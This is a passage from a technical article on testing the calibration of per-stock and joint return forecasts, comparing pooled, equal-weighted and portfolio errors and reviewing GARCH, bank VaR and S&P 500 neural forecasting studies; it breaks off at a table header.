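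Turnover raises the floor even with membership weights. If the index had 500 members at the start of 2014 and 324 of them remained ten years later, at least 676 different stocks belonged to it over the decade. The floor is then about 0.009, compared with 0.0066 for an index whose members never changed.

A researcher who prefers equal weights can first subtract each stock's own floor, though the scores of short-lived stocks remain very noisy.

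### Pooled error and spread between stocks

Membership weights also allow an exact split of the per-stock error. Let p̂ᵢⱼ be the share of stock i's PIT values below level pⱼ, and let p̄ⱼ be the share of all D PIT values below that level, with the stocks thrown together. Because longer-lived stocks contribute more PIT values, p̄ⱼ is the average of the p̂ᵢⱼ with weights nᵢ/D. Each stock's gap has two parts:

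pⱼ − p̂ᵢⱼ = (pⱼ − p̄ⱼ) + (p̄ⱼ − p̂ᵢⱼ).

Squaring this and averaging over stocks makes the cross term vanish, since the second part averages to zero. Adding up the levels gives

per-stock error = Σⱼ (pⱼ − p̄ⱼ)² + Σⱼ Σᵢ (nᵢ/D)(p̂ᵢⱼ − p̄ⱼ)².

The first term is the calibration error of all stock-days pooled, and the second measures the spread between stocks, so the per-stock error is never smaller than the pooled error. A similar identity holds with equal weights, but its first term is the pooled error only if all stocks have equally long histories.

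The spread can account for nearly all of the error. For example, suppose two stocks, A and B, have normal returns and equally long histories. The forecast volatility is 1.2 times the true volatility for A and the true volatility divided by 1.2 for B, so A's forecast is too wide and B's is too narrow.

| Level | Share below it, stock A | Share below it, stock B | Share below it, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
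| 1% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 24.2% | 19.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 84.4% | 75.8% | 80.1% |
| 95% | 97.6% | 91.5% | 94.5% |

Leaving out sampling noise, each stock has a calibration error of 0.10, so the per-stock error is also 0.10, but the pooled error is 0.0005. Judged by the pooled error alone, the model looks almost perfectly calibrated, even though stock B's losses exceed the 1% value at risk more than twice as often as they should. The error that remains after pooling is mostly a slight excess of PIT values near 0 and 1, which makes the forecast tails look too thin although only the volatilities are wrong.

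### Choosing between the averages

The next table compares the three averages. Its third column uses the 550 stocks from the earlier example, which are assumed to be independent. The last column uses the same stocks, but with forecasts that are right for the 500 long-standing members and have 1.4 times the true volatility for the 50 short-lived ones. The last two columns leave out sampling noise.

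| Average | What it measures | Perfect forecasts | Stocks A and B | Only short-lived stocks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership-weighted | Error for the stock behind a randomly chosen stock-day | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.0016 |
| Equal-weighted | Error for a randomly chosen stock that was ever a member | 0.037 | 0.10 | 0.031 |
| Pooled | Error of the quantiles over all stock-days together | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | Below 0.0001 |

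Membership weights are the best default for comparing models, but they make it easy to overlook a model that fails on new members. Tepelyan and Gopal's model could realistically fail this way, because it takes the previous 256 days of a stock's returns as an input, and a new spin-off like Solstice has no such history. A separate pooled score for all stocks in their first year would show the problem better than any of the three averages. The pooled error is useful for correcting every stock's forecast with the same map, because such a map can remove only errors that the stocks share.

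The same cancellation can affect simpler measures. In *Universal Diffusion Models for Implied Volatility Surfaces*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 50 US stocks to generate the next day's return and changes in option prices. They tested it on 2023 and 2024 data for those 50 stocks and 50 others. For each stock, they computed the share of days on which the return fell inside the forecast's 95% interval, then averaged these shares with equal weights. The average was between 93.9% and 96.0% for four versions of their model and 75.1% for VolGAN, an earlier model.

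Equal weights do little harm when the stocks have similar numbers of test days. But coverage can miss its target in either direction, and averaging the misses without squaring them lets them offset each other. In the two-stock example, the 95% interval covers 98.1% of stock A's returns and 89.8% of stock B's. The average is 93.9%, which is also the coverage of one of the diffusion models. That model's intervals may have been about right for every stock, or too wide for half of them and too narrow for the rest. VolGAN's coverage fell so far short that its intervals must have been too narrow for many stocks. The ranking of the diffusion versions is much less certain. Yang and colleagues call the one with 94.5% coverage the best calibrated, but another reached 95.7%, almost as close to 95%, and they trained each version with a single random seed.

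A fourth possibility is to weight stocks by market value, which measures the error for the average dollar invested in the index. If ten companies made up a third of the index's value, they would get a third of the weight. The weights should come from the previous day's closing prices, because market values from the end of the test would give extra weight to stocks that had risen, which is the same bias that comes from using today's index members. The weighted average would still score each stock separately, so it would not test the forecast for a value-weighted portfolio.

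### Why 500 stocks are not 500 observations

Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so their PIT values on the same day are correlated. This is true even of a perfect forecast, because no forecast made the evening before can know which way the market will go. If K stocks are present on all n days and the days are independent, the pooled share of PIT values below level p has variance

[p(1 − p)/(nK)] × [1 + (K − 1)ρ],

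where ρ is the average correlation between the events "PIT value below p" for two stocks on the same day. The K stocks are therefore worth only K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones, and this number can never exceed 1/ρ.

For normal returns with a correlation of 0.3 between any two stocks, ρ is 0.19 at the 50% level and 0.10 at the 5% level. 500 stocks therefore give about as much information as five independent stocks at the 50% level and ten at the 5% level. If stocks crash together more often than the normal distribution implies, the equivalent number at the 5% level is below ten. Over 1,258 days, the pooled error of a perfect forecast averages 0.0023, compared with 0.00003 if the stocks were independent.

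Correlation between stocks leaves the floor of the per-stock error at 0.013, because each stock's expected score depends only on its own days. But it makes the error vary much more around that floor, because the scores of all 500 stocks go up together when the market happens to do much better or worse than forecast. The standard deviation of the error is about 0.003 with a correlation of 0.3, compared with about 0.0005 for independent stocks.

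The correlation also changes over time. For each month, Tepelyan and Gopal measured the correlation that remained between stocks' returns after accounting for the market factors in their model, then subtracted the correlation expected by chance. The excess spiked when the Covid lockdowns began. The hundreds of PIT values from each such day add very little independent evidence because the returns are so correlated.

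Resampling whole days gives a sound estimate of the uncertainty in the per-stock error. The PIT values form a table with a row for each day and a column for each stock, left blank when the stock was outside the index. Each resample draws 1,258 rows at random with replacement and recomputes the per-stock error. The standard deviation of the results from 1,000 resamples estimates the standard error of the original figure. Keeping each row intact preserves the correlation between stocks. Drawing individual stock-days would destroy that correlation and, in the example above, make the standard error about six times too small.

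If the PIT values also depend on those of earlier days, one should draw blocks of consecutive days that last longer than the dependence. The spells in the earlier volatility example last 50 days, so five years yield at most 25 such blocks, and the estimated standard error is itself rough.

Resampled scores contain the noise of the original sample plus the noise of the new draw. For a perfect forecast over 1,258 days, they average about 0.026, twice the floor. They show how much the score varies, but a confidence interval read directly from their percentiles would be too high. To compare two models, one can apply the same draws to both and take the difference in their scores, which cancels most of the extra noise.

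### Which stocks fail, and whether they fall together

If a model's average per-stock error is 0.01 above the floor, its forecast volatility could be about 6% off for every stock, or 1.4 times the true volatility for 15 stocks out of 500 and right for the rest. The average is the same in both cases, but they call for different remedies.

Testing every stock separately at the 5% level would reject about 25 of 500 perfect forecasts by chance. Because the stocks are correlated, the number would be far above 25 in some test periods and far below it in others. Grouping stocks by sector, volatility or time since joining the index, and pooling the PIT values within each group, is usually more informative. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) suggests a similar approach for weather forecasts, with PIT histograms restricted to situations such as when the forecast gives extreme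 events a high probability. The grouping must use only information available before the return, because even a perfect forecast would have PIT values close to 0 among stocks selected because they crashed.

Single-stock scores can't show whether a model has the correlations right, however they are grouped. An equal-weighted portfolio of 500 stocks, each with a daily volatility of 2% and a correlation of 0.3 with every other, has a daily volatility of 1.1%. A model that forecasts each stock perfectly but treats the stocks as independent puts the portfolio's volatility at 0.09%, about a twelfth of the true value. Its per-stock error would be the same if it used the right correlations.

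## Testing the joint forecast through an equal-weighted portfolio

An equal-weighted portfolio holds the same amount of money in every stock, so its return is the average of the stocks' returns. A joint forecast implies a distribution for this average, and the portfolio error is the calibration error of that distribution.

### From joint scenarios to a portfolio error

As with a single stock, one can estimate the portfolio's PIT value from simulated returns. The model generates a joint scenario for the next day, with one return for every stock in that day's universe. The average of these returns is one possible portfolio return. If the model generates 10,000 scenarios, for example, the estimated PIT value is the share of the 10,000 averages that lie below the actual average return. Repeating this for every day of the test gives the PIT values used to calculate the calibration error.

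The table shows the calculation for three stocks and five scenarios, with returns in percent.

| Scenario | Stock A | Stock B | Stock C | Average | Average after reshuffling B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.33 |

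Suppose the actual returns are −2.0%, −1.0% and −1.5%, which average −1.5%. One of the five scenario averages is lower, so the portfolio's PIT value is 0.2. The last column shows the averages after reordering the simulated returns of B and C across scenarios. Each stock still has the same five simulated returns, and therefore the same PIT value. But the large losses no longer fall in the same scenario, so the averages lie much closer to zero and the portfolio's PIT value drops to 0.

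Drawing the stocks independently has the same effect as this reshuffling. Tepelyan and Gopal avoid it by using a single draw of the market factors for all the stocks in a scenario, which makes the simulated returns correlated. Drawing new factors for each stock would treat the stocks as independent. With 500 stocks whose returns are normally distributed and have a true correlation of 0.3, the actual portfolio return would then fall below the forecast's 5% quantile on 45% of days and above the 95% quantile on another 45%. The portfolio error would be about 6.4.

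The portfolio gives only one PIT value a day, so its calibration error has the same sampling floor and noise as a single stock's. Over 1,258 days, a perfect forecast's portfolio error has a standard deviation of about 0.012, four times that of the per-stock error in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3. A difference of 0.01 between two models' portfolio errors is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

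### A wrong correlation that no single stock reveals

Suppose N stocks all have a standard deviation of σ and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

portfolio variance = σ² [1/N + (1 − 1/N) ρ].

With 500 stocks and a correlation of 0.3, the covariances account for 99% of the portfolio's variance. The portfolio's volatility therefore depends almost entirely on the typical volatility of a stock and the average correlation between stocks.

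Suppose the true correlation is 0.2 but the model forecasts 0.3. All returns are normal with a volatility of 2%, and the model has every mean and volatility right. Each stock's forecast is then perfect, so the per-stock error is no higher than its sampling floor. The bracket in the formula is 0.3014 with the forecast correlation and 0.2016 with the true one. The model therefore forecasts a portfolio volatility of 1.10%, which is 22% higher than the true 0.90%. Without sampling noise, the portfolio error is about 0.12, more than three times the 5% critical value for 1,258 days.

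If the model forecasts a correlation of 0.2 and the true correlation is 0.3, the portfolio error is again 0.12, but the forecast now understates losses, which exceed the portfolio's 1% value at risk on 2.9% of days. Smaller errors in the correlation are hard to detect. When the true correlation is 0.3, the average score over 1,258 days reaches the critical value only if the forecast is at most 0.25 or at least 0.36.

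The portfolio error cannot replace the per-stock error, because errors in volatility and correlation can offset each other. If the model that overstates the correlation also understates every stock's volatility by 18%, its portfolio forecast is exactly right, but its per-stock error is about 0.12.

### Other ways to reduce a joint forecast to one number

The average return is one of many functions that can turn a joint forecast into a forecast of a single number, which has a PIT value. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) shows that the choice of function has few restrictions. For each forecast, one applies the function to every scenario and to the actual returns, then finds the share of scenarios with a lower value than the actual returns. If the joint forecast is right, these shares are uniformly distributed. Weather forecasters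 call such a function a pre-rank function because it is applied before the outcome is ranked among the scenarios.

The joint CDF, the direct counterpart of F(y) for one stock, is of little use with many stocks. It gives the probability that every stock does no better than it actually did, and with 500 stocks that probability is practically zero on any day, whether the forecast is good or bad. More useful functions focus on one property of the returns. The names in the table come from Allen and colleagues and from *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues, 2026), which mainly uses pre-rank functions to train models.

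| Function | Value for one day's returns | Main use for stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The return of one chosen stock | Tests that stock's own forecast |
| Location | The average return | Tests the equal-weighted portfolio |
| Scale | The variance of the returns across stocks | Tests how far apart the stocks end up |
| Dependence | Minus the average squared difference between chosen pairs, divided by the variance across stocks | Tests which stocks move together |
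| Energy score | The average distance from the returns to the forecast scenarios | Tests many properties at once |

Using the scale function, or dispersion, alongside the portfolio return helps show whether an error in the forecast volatilities or in the forecast correlation is more likely. For equally volatile and equally correlated stocks, the expected variance across stocks is very nearly σ²(1 − ρ), while the variance of the portfolio return is close to σ²ρ. Volatilities that are too high therefore overstate both, whereas a correlation that is too high overstates the portfolio's variance but understates dispersion.

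Dispersion can also be much more sensitive. In the example with a forecast correlation of 0.3 and a true one of 0.2, the actual variance across stocks is on average 14% higher than forecast. With 500 stocks and normally distributed returns, chance moves this variance by only about 6% a day, and a typical day has a PIT value of about 0.98. A few weeks of data would be enough to reject the forecast. Real returns have heavier tails and less predictable volatilities, which makes the daily variance noisier. The result would be the same if the correlation were right and the forecast volatilities were 6.5% too low. Allen and colleagues consider it inherently difficult to tell errors in spread from errors in dependence using a single day's outcome.

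Their dependence function divides by the variance across the outcomes to reduce this problem. They pair outcomes that are a fixed distance apart, such as those at neighbouring points on a map or in successive hours. Stocks have no such order, but one could pair companies from the same industry. The function would then show whether those companies move together as closely as the model implies.

Allen and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each with ten correlated normal variables, and tested forecasts with a wrong mean, variance or correlation. The location function clearly revealed errors in the mean but reacted only slightly to the others. The scale function detected wrong variances, and the dependence function detected wrong correlations without reacting to wrong variances. With the energy score, the histogram had the same shape for almost every error, so it showed that a forecast was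 wrong but not whether the error was in the mean, variance or correlation.

### Tests based on the energy score

The advantage of the energy score is that it works as a single test of the whole joint forecast. It is the multivariate counterpart of the CRPS. For a forecast F and an outcome y, it is

E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X*‖,

where X and X* are independent draws from F, and the bars denote the ordinary straight-line distance, here in a space with one dimension for each stock. Only the first term depends on the outcome.

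In *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle turn this term into two tests. Both use two separate sets of scenarios from the same forecast and compute the average distance from each scenario in the first set, and from the actual outcome, to the scenarios in the second. The share of scenarios in the first set with a distance no greater than the outcome's is a PIT value, and one test checks whether these values are uniform across forecasts. The other is a t-test of whether the outcome's distance equals the expected distance on average. It is easier to interpret, because an outcome distance that is larger than expected on average means that the forecasts were overconfident, but periods of overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out.

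Knüppel and colleagues measured how well the tests detect a wrong correlation by simulating 200 periods of normally distributed data in which every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.4, while the forecast assumed 0.5. The table shows the share of 5,000 simulations in which each test rejected the forecast at the 5% level. The average-rank test averages the variables' own PIT values, so it is similar to testing an equal-weighted portfolio.

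| Number of variables | Average rank | Energy score, uniformity | Energy score, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| 10 | 47% | 58% | 8% |
| 50 | 61% | 100% | 11% |

The uniformity test improves greatly with more variables, while the average-rank test improves little beyond ten. With 50 variables, the portfolio error would do worse than either. This error in the correlation raises its average score only from 0.08 to 0.12, and a perfect forecast scores above 0.23 in 5% of 200-day tests. Part of the difference arises because Knüppel and colleagues compare the moments of the PIT values with those of a uniform distribution, which is more sensitive to a wrong spread than the sum of squared gaps.

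They also forecast the daily returns of ten stock indexes from 2010 to 2021, using the 2,496 days with no missing data. The indexes cover Brazil, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, Spain, Switzerland, the UK, the US and Europe as a whole. For each index, they estimated 1,000 quantiles of the next return from its volatility over the past day, week and month. They then combined the ten sets of quantiles into 1,000 joint scenarios by matching them to the ranks of each index's volatility-adjusted returns over the previous 1,000 days. If two indexes had their lowest adjusted returns on the same day, their lowest quantiles end up in the same scenario.

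Neither test rejected the joint forecast, with p-values of 59% for uniformity and 17% for the t-test. Knüppel and colleagues also paired the same quantiles in random order, which made the indexes independent. Both tests rejected this version with p-values below 0.1%, although the forecast for each index was unchanged. Of the 20 tests on individual indexes, one rejected at the 5% level, the number expected by chance.

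The rejection shows that the tests can detect a forecast that omits all correlation among ten indexes. They may still miss a forecast correlation of 0.3 where 0.2 is right, or an error confined to a few markets. Distances also give more weight to volatile assets, so a user who wants all 500 stocks to count equally should first divide each stock's returns by its past volatility.

### One portfolio among infinitely many

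According to the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all weighted sums of a set of variables determine their joint distribution. For stock returns, a weighted sum is the return of a portfolio, and negative weights are short positions, which gain when the stock falls. To prove the theorem, let Y be the vector of returns and t any vector of weights. The characteristic function of the joint distribution at t, E[exp(i t·Y)], is also the characteristic function of the single variable t·Y, evaluated at 1. A characteristic function determines its distribution, so the distributions of all portfolios determine the joint distribution.

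A joint forecast for a given day is therefore right exactly when it is right for every possible portfolio, and the equal-weighted portfolio is only one of the infinitely many that 500 stocks can form. If the returns are normal and their means are known, a finite number of portfolios is enough, because the variances of the 500 stocks and of the 124,750 two-stock portfolios, one for each pair, determine all the covariances. The equal-weighted portfolio provides only one equation for these 125,250 unknown variances and covariances. Even uniform PIT values for every portfolio would not rule out errors that cancel over time, as they do for the unfocused forecaster, because the test pools PIT values from many days.

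Testing only the equal-weighted portfolio can miss large errors in the forecast for a long-short portfolio. Suppose 500 stocks, each with a volatility of 2%, are split equally between two sectors. The true correlation between two stocks is 0.4 if they are in the same sector and 0.2 if they are not. A long-short investor buys one sector and shorts the same dollar amount of the other.

| Correlations | Volatility, equal-weighted portfolio | Volatility, long-short portfolio |
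|---|---|---|
| Truth: 0.4 within, 0.2 between | 1.10% | 1.27% |
| Forecast: 0.35 within, 0.25 between | 1.10% | 0.91% |
| Forecast: 0.3 for every pair | 1.10% | 0.15% |

Both forecasts are right for every stock and, to within 0.1%, for the volatility of the equal-weighted portfolio. But losses on the long-short portfolio exceed the 1% value at risk on 4.9% of days under the milder error and on 39% of days under the larger one. Market-wide movements dominate the equal-weighted portfolio but cancel out in the long-short portfolio, whose risk comes from the difference between the two kinds of correlation.

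Optimised portfolios are riskier still, because the optimisation uses the forecast being tested. Suppose an investor estimates all the covariances from 1,000 days of normal returns on 500 stocks, then chooses the weights with the lowest forecast variance. These weights favour combinations whose risk the estimates understate by chance. The forecast variance is about half the lowest variance actually achievable, and the portfolio's actual variance is about twice that minimum. Its volatility is therefore double the forecast, and its losses exceed the 1% value at risk on about 12% of days. For the equal-weighted portfolio, whose weights do not depend on the estimates, the same covariances give a volatility with a standard error of only about 2%.

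A factor model reduces this problem because it has far fewer parameters to estimate, but the optimisation still exploits the remaining errors. Tepelyan and Gopal used their forecasts to construct long-short portfolios and judged the portfolios by their returns relative to risk. A calibration error for those portfolios would have tested the joint forecast more severely than one for the equal-weighted portfolio.

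Laajil and colleagues propose choosing directions by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums with the largest forecast variance. In a simulation with ten normal variables, they changed the covariances without changing any variable's own distribution. Tests on the principal components detected the error, while the test based on the location function did not. For stocks, the leading component is usually close to the whole market, and later ones resemble long-short portfolios. But a minimum-variance portfolio relies on the components with the smallest forecast variance, so testing only the leading ones could miss errors that affect it. The most relevant test uses the portfolios that the investor intends to hold, with weights fixed before each day's return.

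### Forecasting the portfolio directly

Anyone interested in only one portfolio can avoid the joint forecast by fitting a GARCH model to the portfolio's past returns. This univariate model has few parameters and responds directly to changes in the portfolio's volatility. However, it cannot show how buying or selling a stock would change the risk, and it needs adjusting when the holdings change. One way to adjust it is to apply today's weights to past stock returns and refit the model to the resulting series.

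The largest early comparison of the two approaches favoured the univariate model. In *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2001; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002), Berkowitz and O'Brien used daily trading profits and 1% value-at-risk forecasts from six large US banks. The data run from January 1998 to March 2000, with an earlier start for one bank. They compared the banks' models, which combined tens of thousands of positions and thousands of risk factors, against a univariate GARCH model with normal shocks, fitted to each bank's total daily profit or loss.

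The six banks' data covered 3,640 days in total, so correct forecasts would have produced about 36 exceedances, which are days with a loss larger than the value at risk. The banks' models had 16 and the GARCH models had 43. The banks' forecasts were therefore too cautious on average, but 14 of their 16 exceedances fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. For four of the five banks with exceedances, the GARCH value at risk rose during those months by 80% to 250% from its average over the previous three months. The banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%. For five of the six banks, the GARCH model also gave a lower average value at risk, which would have meant lower capital requirements.

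Formal tests of the number and independence of exceedances hardly distinguished the two approaches. The comparison is also limited as a test of joint modelling, because none of the banks' models systematically tracked changes in variances and covariances. It therefore compared joint models with slow-moving volatility to univariate models with fast-moving volatility. Some banks added up the value at risk of separate sub-portfolios as if all of them would suffer their worst losses together. Regulation required estimates to reflect at least a year of volatility and penalised banks only for too many exceedances. The reported profits also included fee income, which the banks left out of their forecasts but the GARCH models picked up from the data.

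Bank models did no better in the next crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that banks' VaR models were highly conservative before the financial crisis, but that during it losses exceeded VaR too often and in clusters. GARCH models of the banks' trading revenues were the most accurate in the crisis. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, also found that GARCH models with Student's t shocks handled extreme losses better than the banks' own models at seven large international banks.

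A fairer comparison uses GARCH in both the univariate and the multivariate models. Santos, Nogales and Ruiz (2013), in *Comparing Univariate and Multivariate Models to Forecast Portfolio Value-at-Risk*, fitted univariate models to the returns of equal-weighted portfolios and multivariate models to the returns of the portfolios' components. Their main multivariate model, dynamic conditional correlation (DCC), has a GARCH equation for each asset and updates the correlations every day.

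Santos and colleagues first simulated ten assets in three ways, none of which matched a model being tested. As with the banks, counting exceedances gave no clear winner. They then compared the models' 1% quantile forecasts using a loss function that penalises both exceedances and unnecessarily high values at risk. DCC was significantly better than univariate GARCH in 50%, 20% and 21% of the samples from the three simulations, and significantly worse in 0%, 8% and 17%. The multivariate models again did better on three large portfolios of real assets, tested over 1,000 days, and the researchers judged DCC with Student's t shocks the most suitable.

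They point out that earlier studies favouring univariate models mostly used portfolios of three or four assets, and that some held the correlations constant. *Estimating portfolio value at risk with GARCH and MGARCH models* fits this pattern, since univariate GARCH gave better value-at-risk estimates at the 5% level for five Colombian assets. The simulations suggest that the extra information in the components can outweigh the drawback of estimating more parameters, though the advantage depends heavily on how the returns are generated.

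The portfolio error is a poor measure of that advantage because it does not reward a joint model for sharper forecasts. Tepelyan and Gopal compare their joint model with GARCH fitted directly to the equal-weighted portfolio, but a lower portfolio error for GARCH would not show that its forecasts are more useful. The log score or the CRPS of the portfolio return would compare the two models more fairly.

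## The S&P 500 experiments and what they show about tails

Two Bloomberg studies report both the per-stock error and the portfolio error of forecasts for the S&P 500. Tepelyan and Gopal published the first in November 2023, and Gopal published the second, NeuralFactors, in August 2024. In both studies, the researchers trained their models on daily returns from 1996 to 2013 and chose between versions of each model on a validation period from 2014 to 2018 (1,258 trading days). The test period runs from 2019 to 2022 in the first study (1,008 days) and from 2019 to 2023 in the second (1,258 days).

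### The 2023 model

The 2023 model has two parts. The first forecasts the next day's returns on a broad set of indices for US and foreign stocks, industry sectors, bonds and commodities. Tepelyan and Gopal reduce these indices to a smaller set of factors by principal component analysis. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates data from hidden random variables, then uses the previous 256 days to produce a distribution for the next day's factors. The second part forecasts a stock's return given the next day's factors and the stock's own past. It starts from a normal inverse Gaussian distribution, which has adjustable skew and tail weight, and reshapes it with an invertible function that another network learns.

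Tepelyan and Gopal use one network for all stocks. A network trained on Apple alone did not forecast Apple's returns better than GARCH, but the forecasts kept improving as they added other companies to the training data.

They compared the model with two kinds of GARCH and a classical factor model. GJR-GARCH lets a fall in price raise volatility more than an equally large rise. The classical model treats the factors as normally distributed, with a moving average and covariance, and makes each stock's return a linear function of them. For the portfolio error, they fitted GARCH directly to the past returns of the equal-weighted portfolio. The last two rows of the table, which are not from their paper, give the average score of a perfect forecast, with an allowance for turnover in the index, and the 5% critical value for one series.

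| Forecast | Per-stock error, 2014–2018 | Portfolio error, 2014–2018 | Per-stock error, 2019–2022 | Portfolio error, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.017 |
| GARCH, skewed Student's t | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 0.006 |
| GJR-GARCH, skewed Student's t | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| Classical factor model | 0.119 | 0.098 | 0.143 | 0.123 |
| Perfect forecast, average | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
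| 5% critical value | – | 0.037 | – | 0.046 |

In the test period, GARCH has the lowest portfolio error, at 0.006, and the 2023 model has an error of 0.017. Both are compatible with perfect calibration, since a perfectly calibrated forecast would score above 0.017 in about a third of such periods and above 0.006 in about four-fifths of them. The ranking is therefore little evidence that GARCH is better calibrated. Only the classical factor model, of the four tested, is clearly miscalibrated in this period.

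The validation period is more informative. The 2023 model's portfolio error of 0.010 is about the median for a perfect forecast, while GARCH's 0.063 is just above the 1% critical value of 0.059. GARCH would get that score if its volatility were about 13% off. The per-stock errors also differ by more than chance would explain. After subtracting the floor, they correspond to typical volatility errors of about 8% for the 2023 model and 14% for GARCH. This comparison somewhat favours the 2023 model, because Tepelyan and Gopal used the same years to choose its design. In the test period, the per-stock errors are practically equal, at 0.045 and 0.044.

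The model's advantage over GARCH is clearer in the log score, which also rewards sharpness. For single stocks in the test period, the model averaged 1.054, compared with 1.163 for GARCH with the same skewed t distribution.

### The correlation that the factors leave unexplained

The portfolio error rose from 0.010 to 0.017 in the test period. Because that period is shorter, even a perfect forecast's average score would rise from 0.013 to 0.017. Tepelyan and Gopal suggested that correlations had changed or that a new factor had begun to drive stock returns, but neither is needed to explain the rise.

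Tepelyan and Gopal had separate evidence from the correlations between stocks. Their model assumes that stocks are independent once the factors are known. To check this, they standardized each stock's daily return using the mean and standard deviation that the model gives for that day's actual factors. They then calculated the correlation between every pair of stocks in each calendar month and took the root mean square. For independent returns, this would be about √(1/(n − 1)) over n days, or 0.22 for a month of 21 trading days. They subtracted this amount and called the remainder excess correlation. It spiked at the start of the Covid lockdowns and was higher in the test period than before.

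Even a small excess can reflect substantial correlations that the factors do not explain, because the squares of the chance and true correlations add. If the true remaining correlations were typically 0.1, the root mean square in a 21-day month would be about √(0.05 + 0.01) = 0.245, only 0.02 above the level from chance alone.

A spike can also arise when the returns left over after removing the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose their signs are independent, but on one day of the month all of them are three times as large as the model expects. That day dominates every pair's sample correlation, and the root mean square correlation rises from 0.22 to nearly 0.3. March 2020 had many such days. The excess correlation is therefore evidence against independence, but it could come from a missing factor or from a shock that made all stocks more volatile at once.

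### NeuralFactors

The 2023 model needs a list of indices chosen in advance. NeuralFactors learns its factors from the stock returns instead. For each stock, a neural network reads the previous 256 days of returns and other data, and outputs an expected return α, a vector β of sensitivities to 64 factors, a noise scale and a number of degrees of freedom. The next day's return is

r = α + β·z + noise,

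where z contains the 64 factor returns and both z and the noise follow Student's t distributions. The distribution of z is the same every day, so any change in the forecast covariances has to come through the sensitivities and noise scales.

This structure means the model needs much less computation to run. A formula gives the covariance matrix without simulation, and once the network has processed a stock, further scenarios require only new draws of the factors and noise. Gopal reports that a full evaluation of the 2023 model takes 2,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 24 to train NeuralFactors and one to evaluate it.

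Gopal tested four versions, two that processed past data with attention, the mechanism behind large language models, and two that used an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older kind of network for sequences. One version of each kind used only the "base" features (stock returns and market indices), and the other added company accounts, industry, trading volume and options data. Gopal compared them with GARCH, the 2023 model and probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), a factor model that estimates sensitivities from past returns alone. Gopal reran the 2023 model with the additional features and copied its original validation results.

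| Forecast | Per-stock error, 2014–2018 | Portfolio error, 2014–2018 | Per-stock error, 2019–2023 | Portfolio error, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralFactors, attention, all features | 0.110 | 0.360 | 0.042 | 0.074 |
| NeuralFactors, LSTM, all features | 0.136 | 0.342 | 0.048 | 0.063 |
| NeuralFactors, attention, base features | 0.142 | 0.395 | 0.075 | 0.133 |
| NeuralFactors, LSTM, base features | 0.105 | 0.377 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
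| 2023 model, all features | 0.092 | 0.078 | 0.086 | 0.107 |
| 2023 model, original | 0.036 | 0.010 | – | – |
| PPCA, 12 factors | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.741 | 0.433 |
| GARCH, skewed Student's t | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.005 |

The main version, with attention and all features, has a portfolio error of 0.360 in the validation period, about six times the 1% critical value and too large to plausibly be due to chance. The other three versions have similar errors, so the cause is probably something all four share. In the test period, the main version's error falls to 0.074, still above the 1% critical value of 0.059. GARCH's error is 0.005, which is again compatible with perfect calibration.

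Gopal describes NeuralFactors as the best model on per-stock error in the test period and the second best on portfolio error. Both descriptions fit the LSTM version with base features, which has a per-stock error of 0.032 and a portfolio error of 0.038. But that version had the worst validation log score of the four, so nobody would have chosen it on that score. The version with the best validation log score has a per-stock test error of 0.042 and a portfolio test error of 0.074.

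The two papers also report different log scores for GARCH with a skewed t distribution. For single stocks in 2014 to 2018, its average score is 0.856 in the first paper and 0.774 in the second, although its calibration errors barely differ. The change, which Gopal does not explain, reduces the 2023 model's lead over GARCH from 0.128 to 0.046.

No later study found so far reports both errors. *Enhancing OHLC Data with Timing Features* (Tepelyan, 2025) used the same formula with 100 levels for one-minute price changes, but it forecast each stock separately and left correlations between stocks to future work. *PanelGP* (Ruglioni and Filipovic, 2026) produced joint monthly forecasts for members of the S&P 500 and evaluated them by log scores, portfolio results and variances. Yang and colleagues tested the return forecasts from their option-price models only by the coverage of 95% intervals.

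### How Gopal scored the covariances

The covariance of 324 stocks is a matrix that changes every day, and each day supplies only one set of returns to check it against. Gopal dealt with this by whitening the returns. If μ is the vector of forecast means for the day and Σ the forecast covariance matrix, the whitened returns are

r̃ = Σ^(−1/2) (r − μ).

For a single stock, the whitened return is the return minus its forecast mean, divided by its forecast volatility. For many stocks, the matrix Σ^(−1/2) also removes the forecast correlations. If the forecasts are right, the whitened returns have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated on every day, so they can be pooled over the whole period. Their covariance matrix should then be close to the identity matrix.

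Gopal measured the distance from the identity matrix using the mean squared error (MSE) of the entries and Box's M, a statistic that compares covariance matrices through their determinants. Lower values are better for both.

| Forecast | MSE, 2014–2018 | Box's M, 2014–2018 | MSE, 2019–2023 | Box's M, 2019–2023 |
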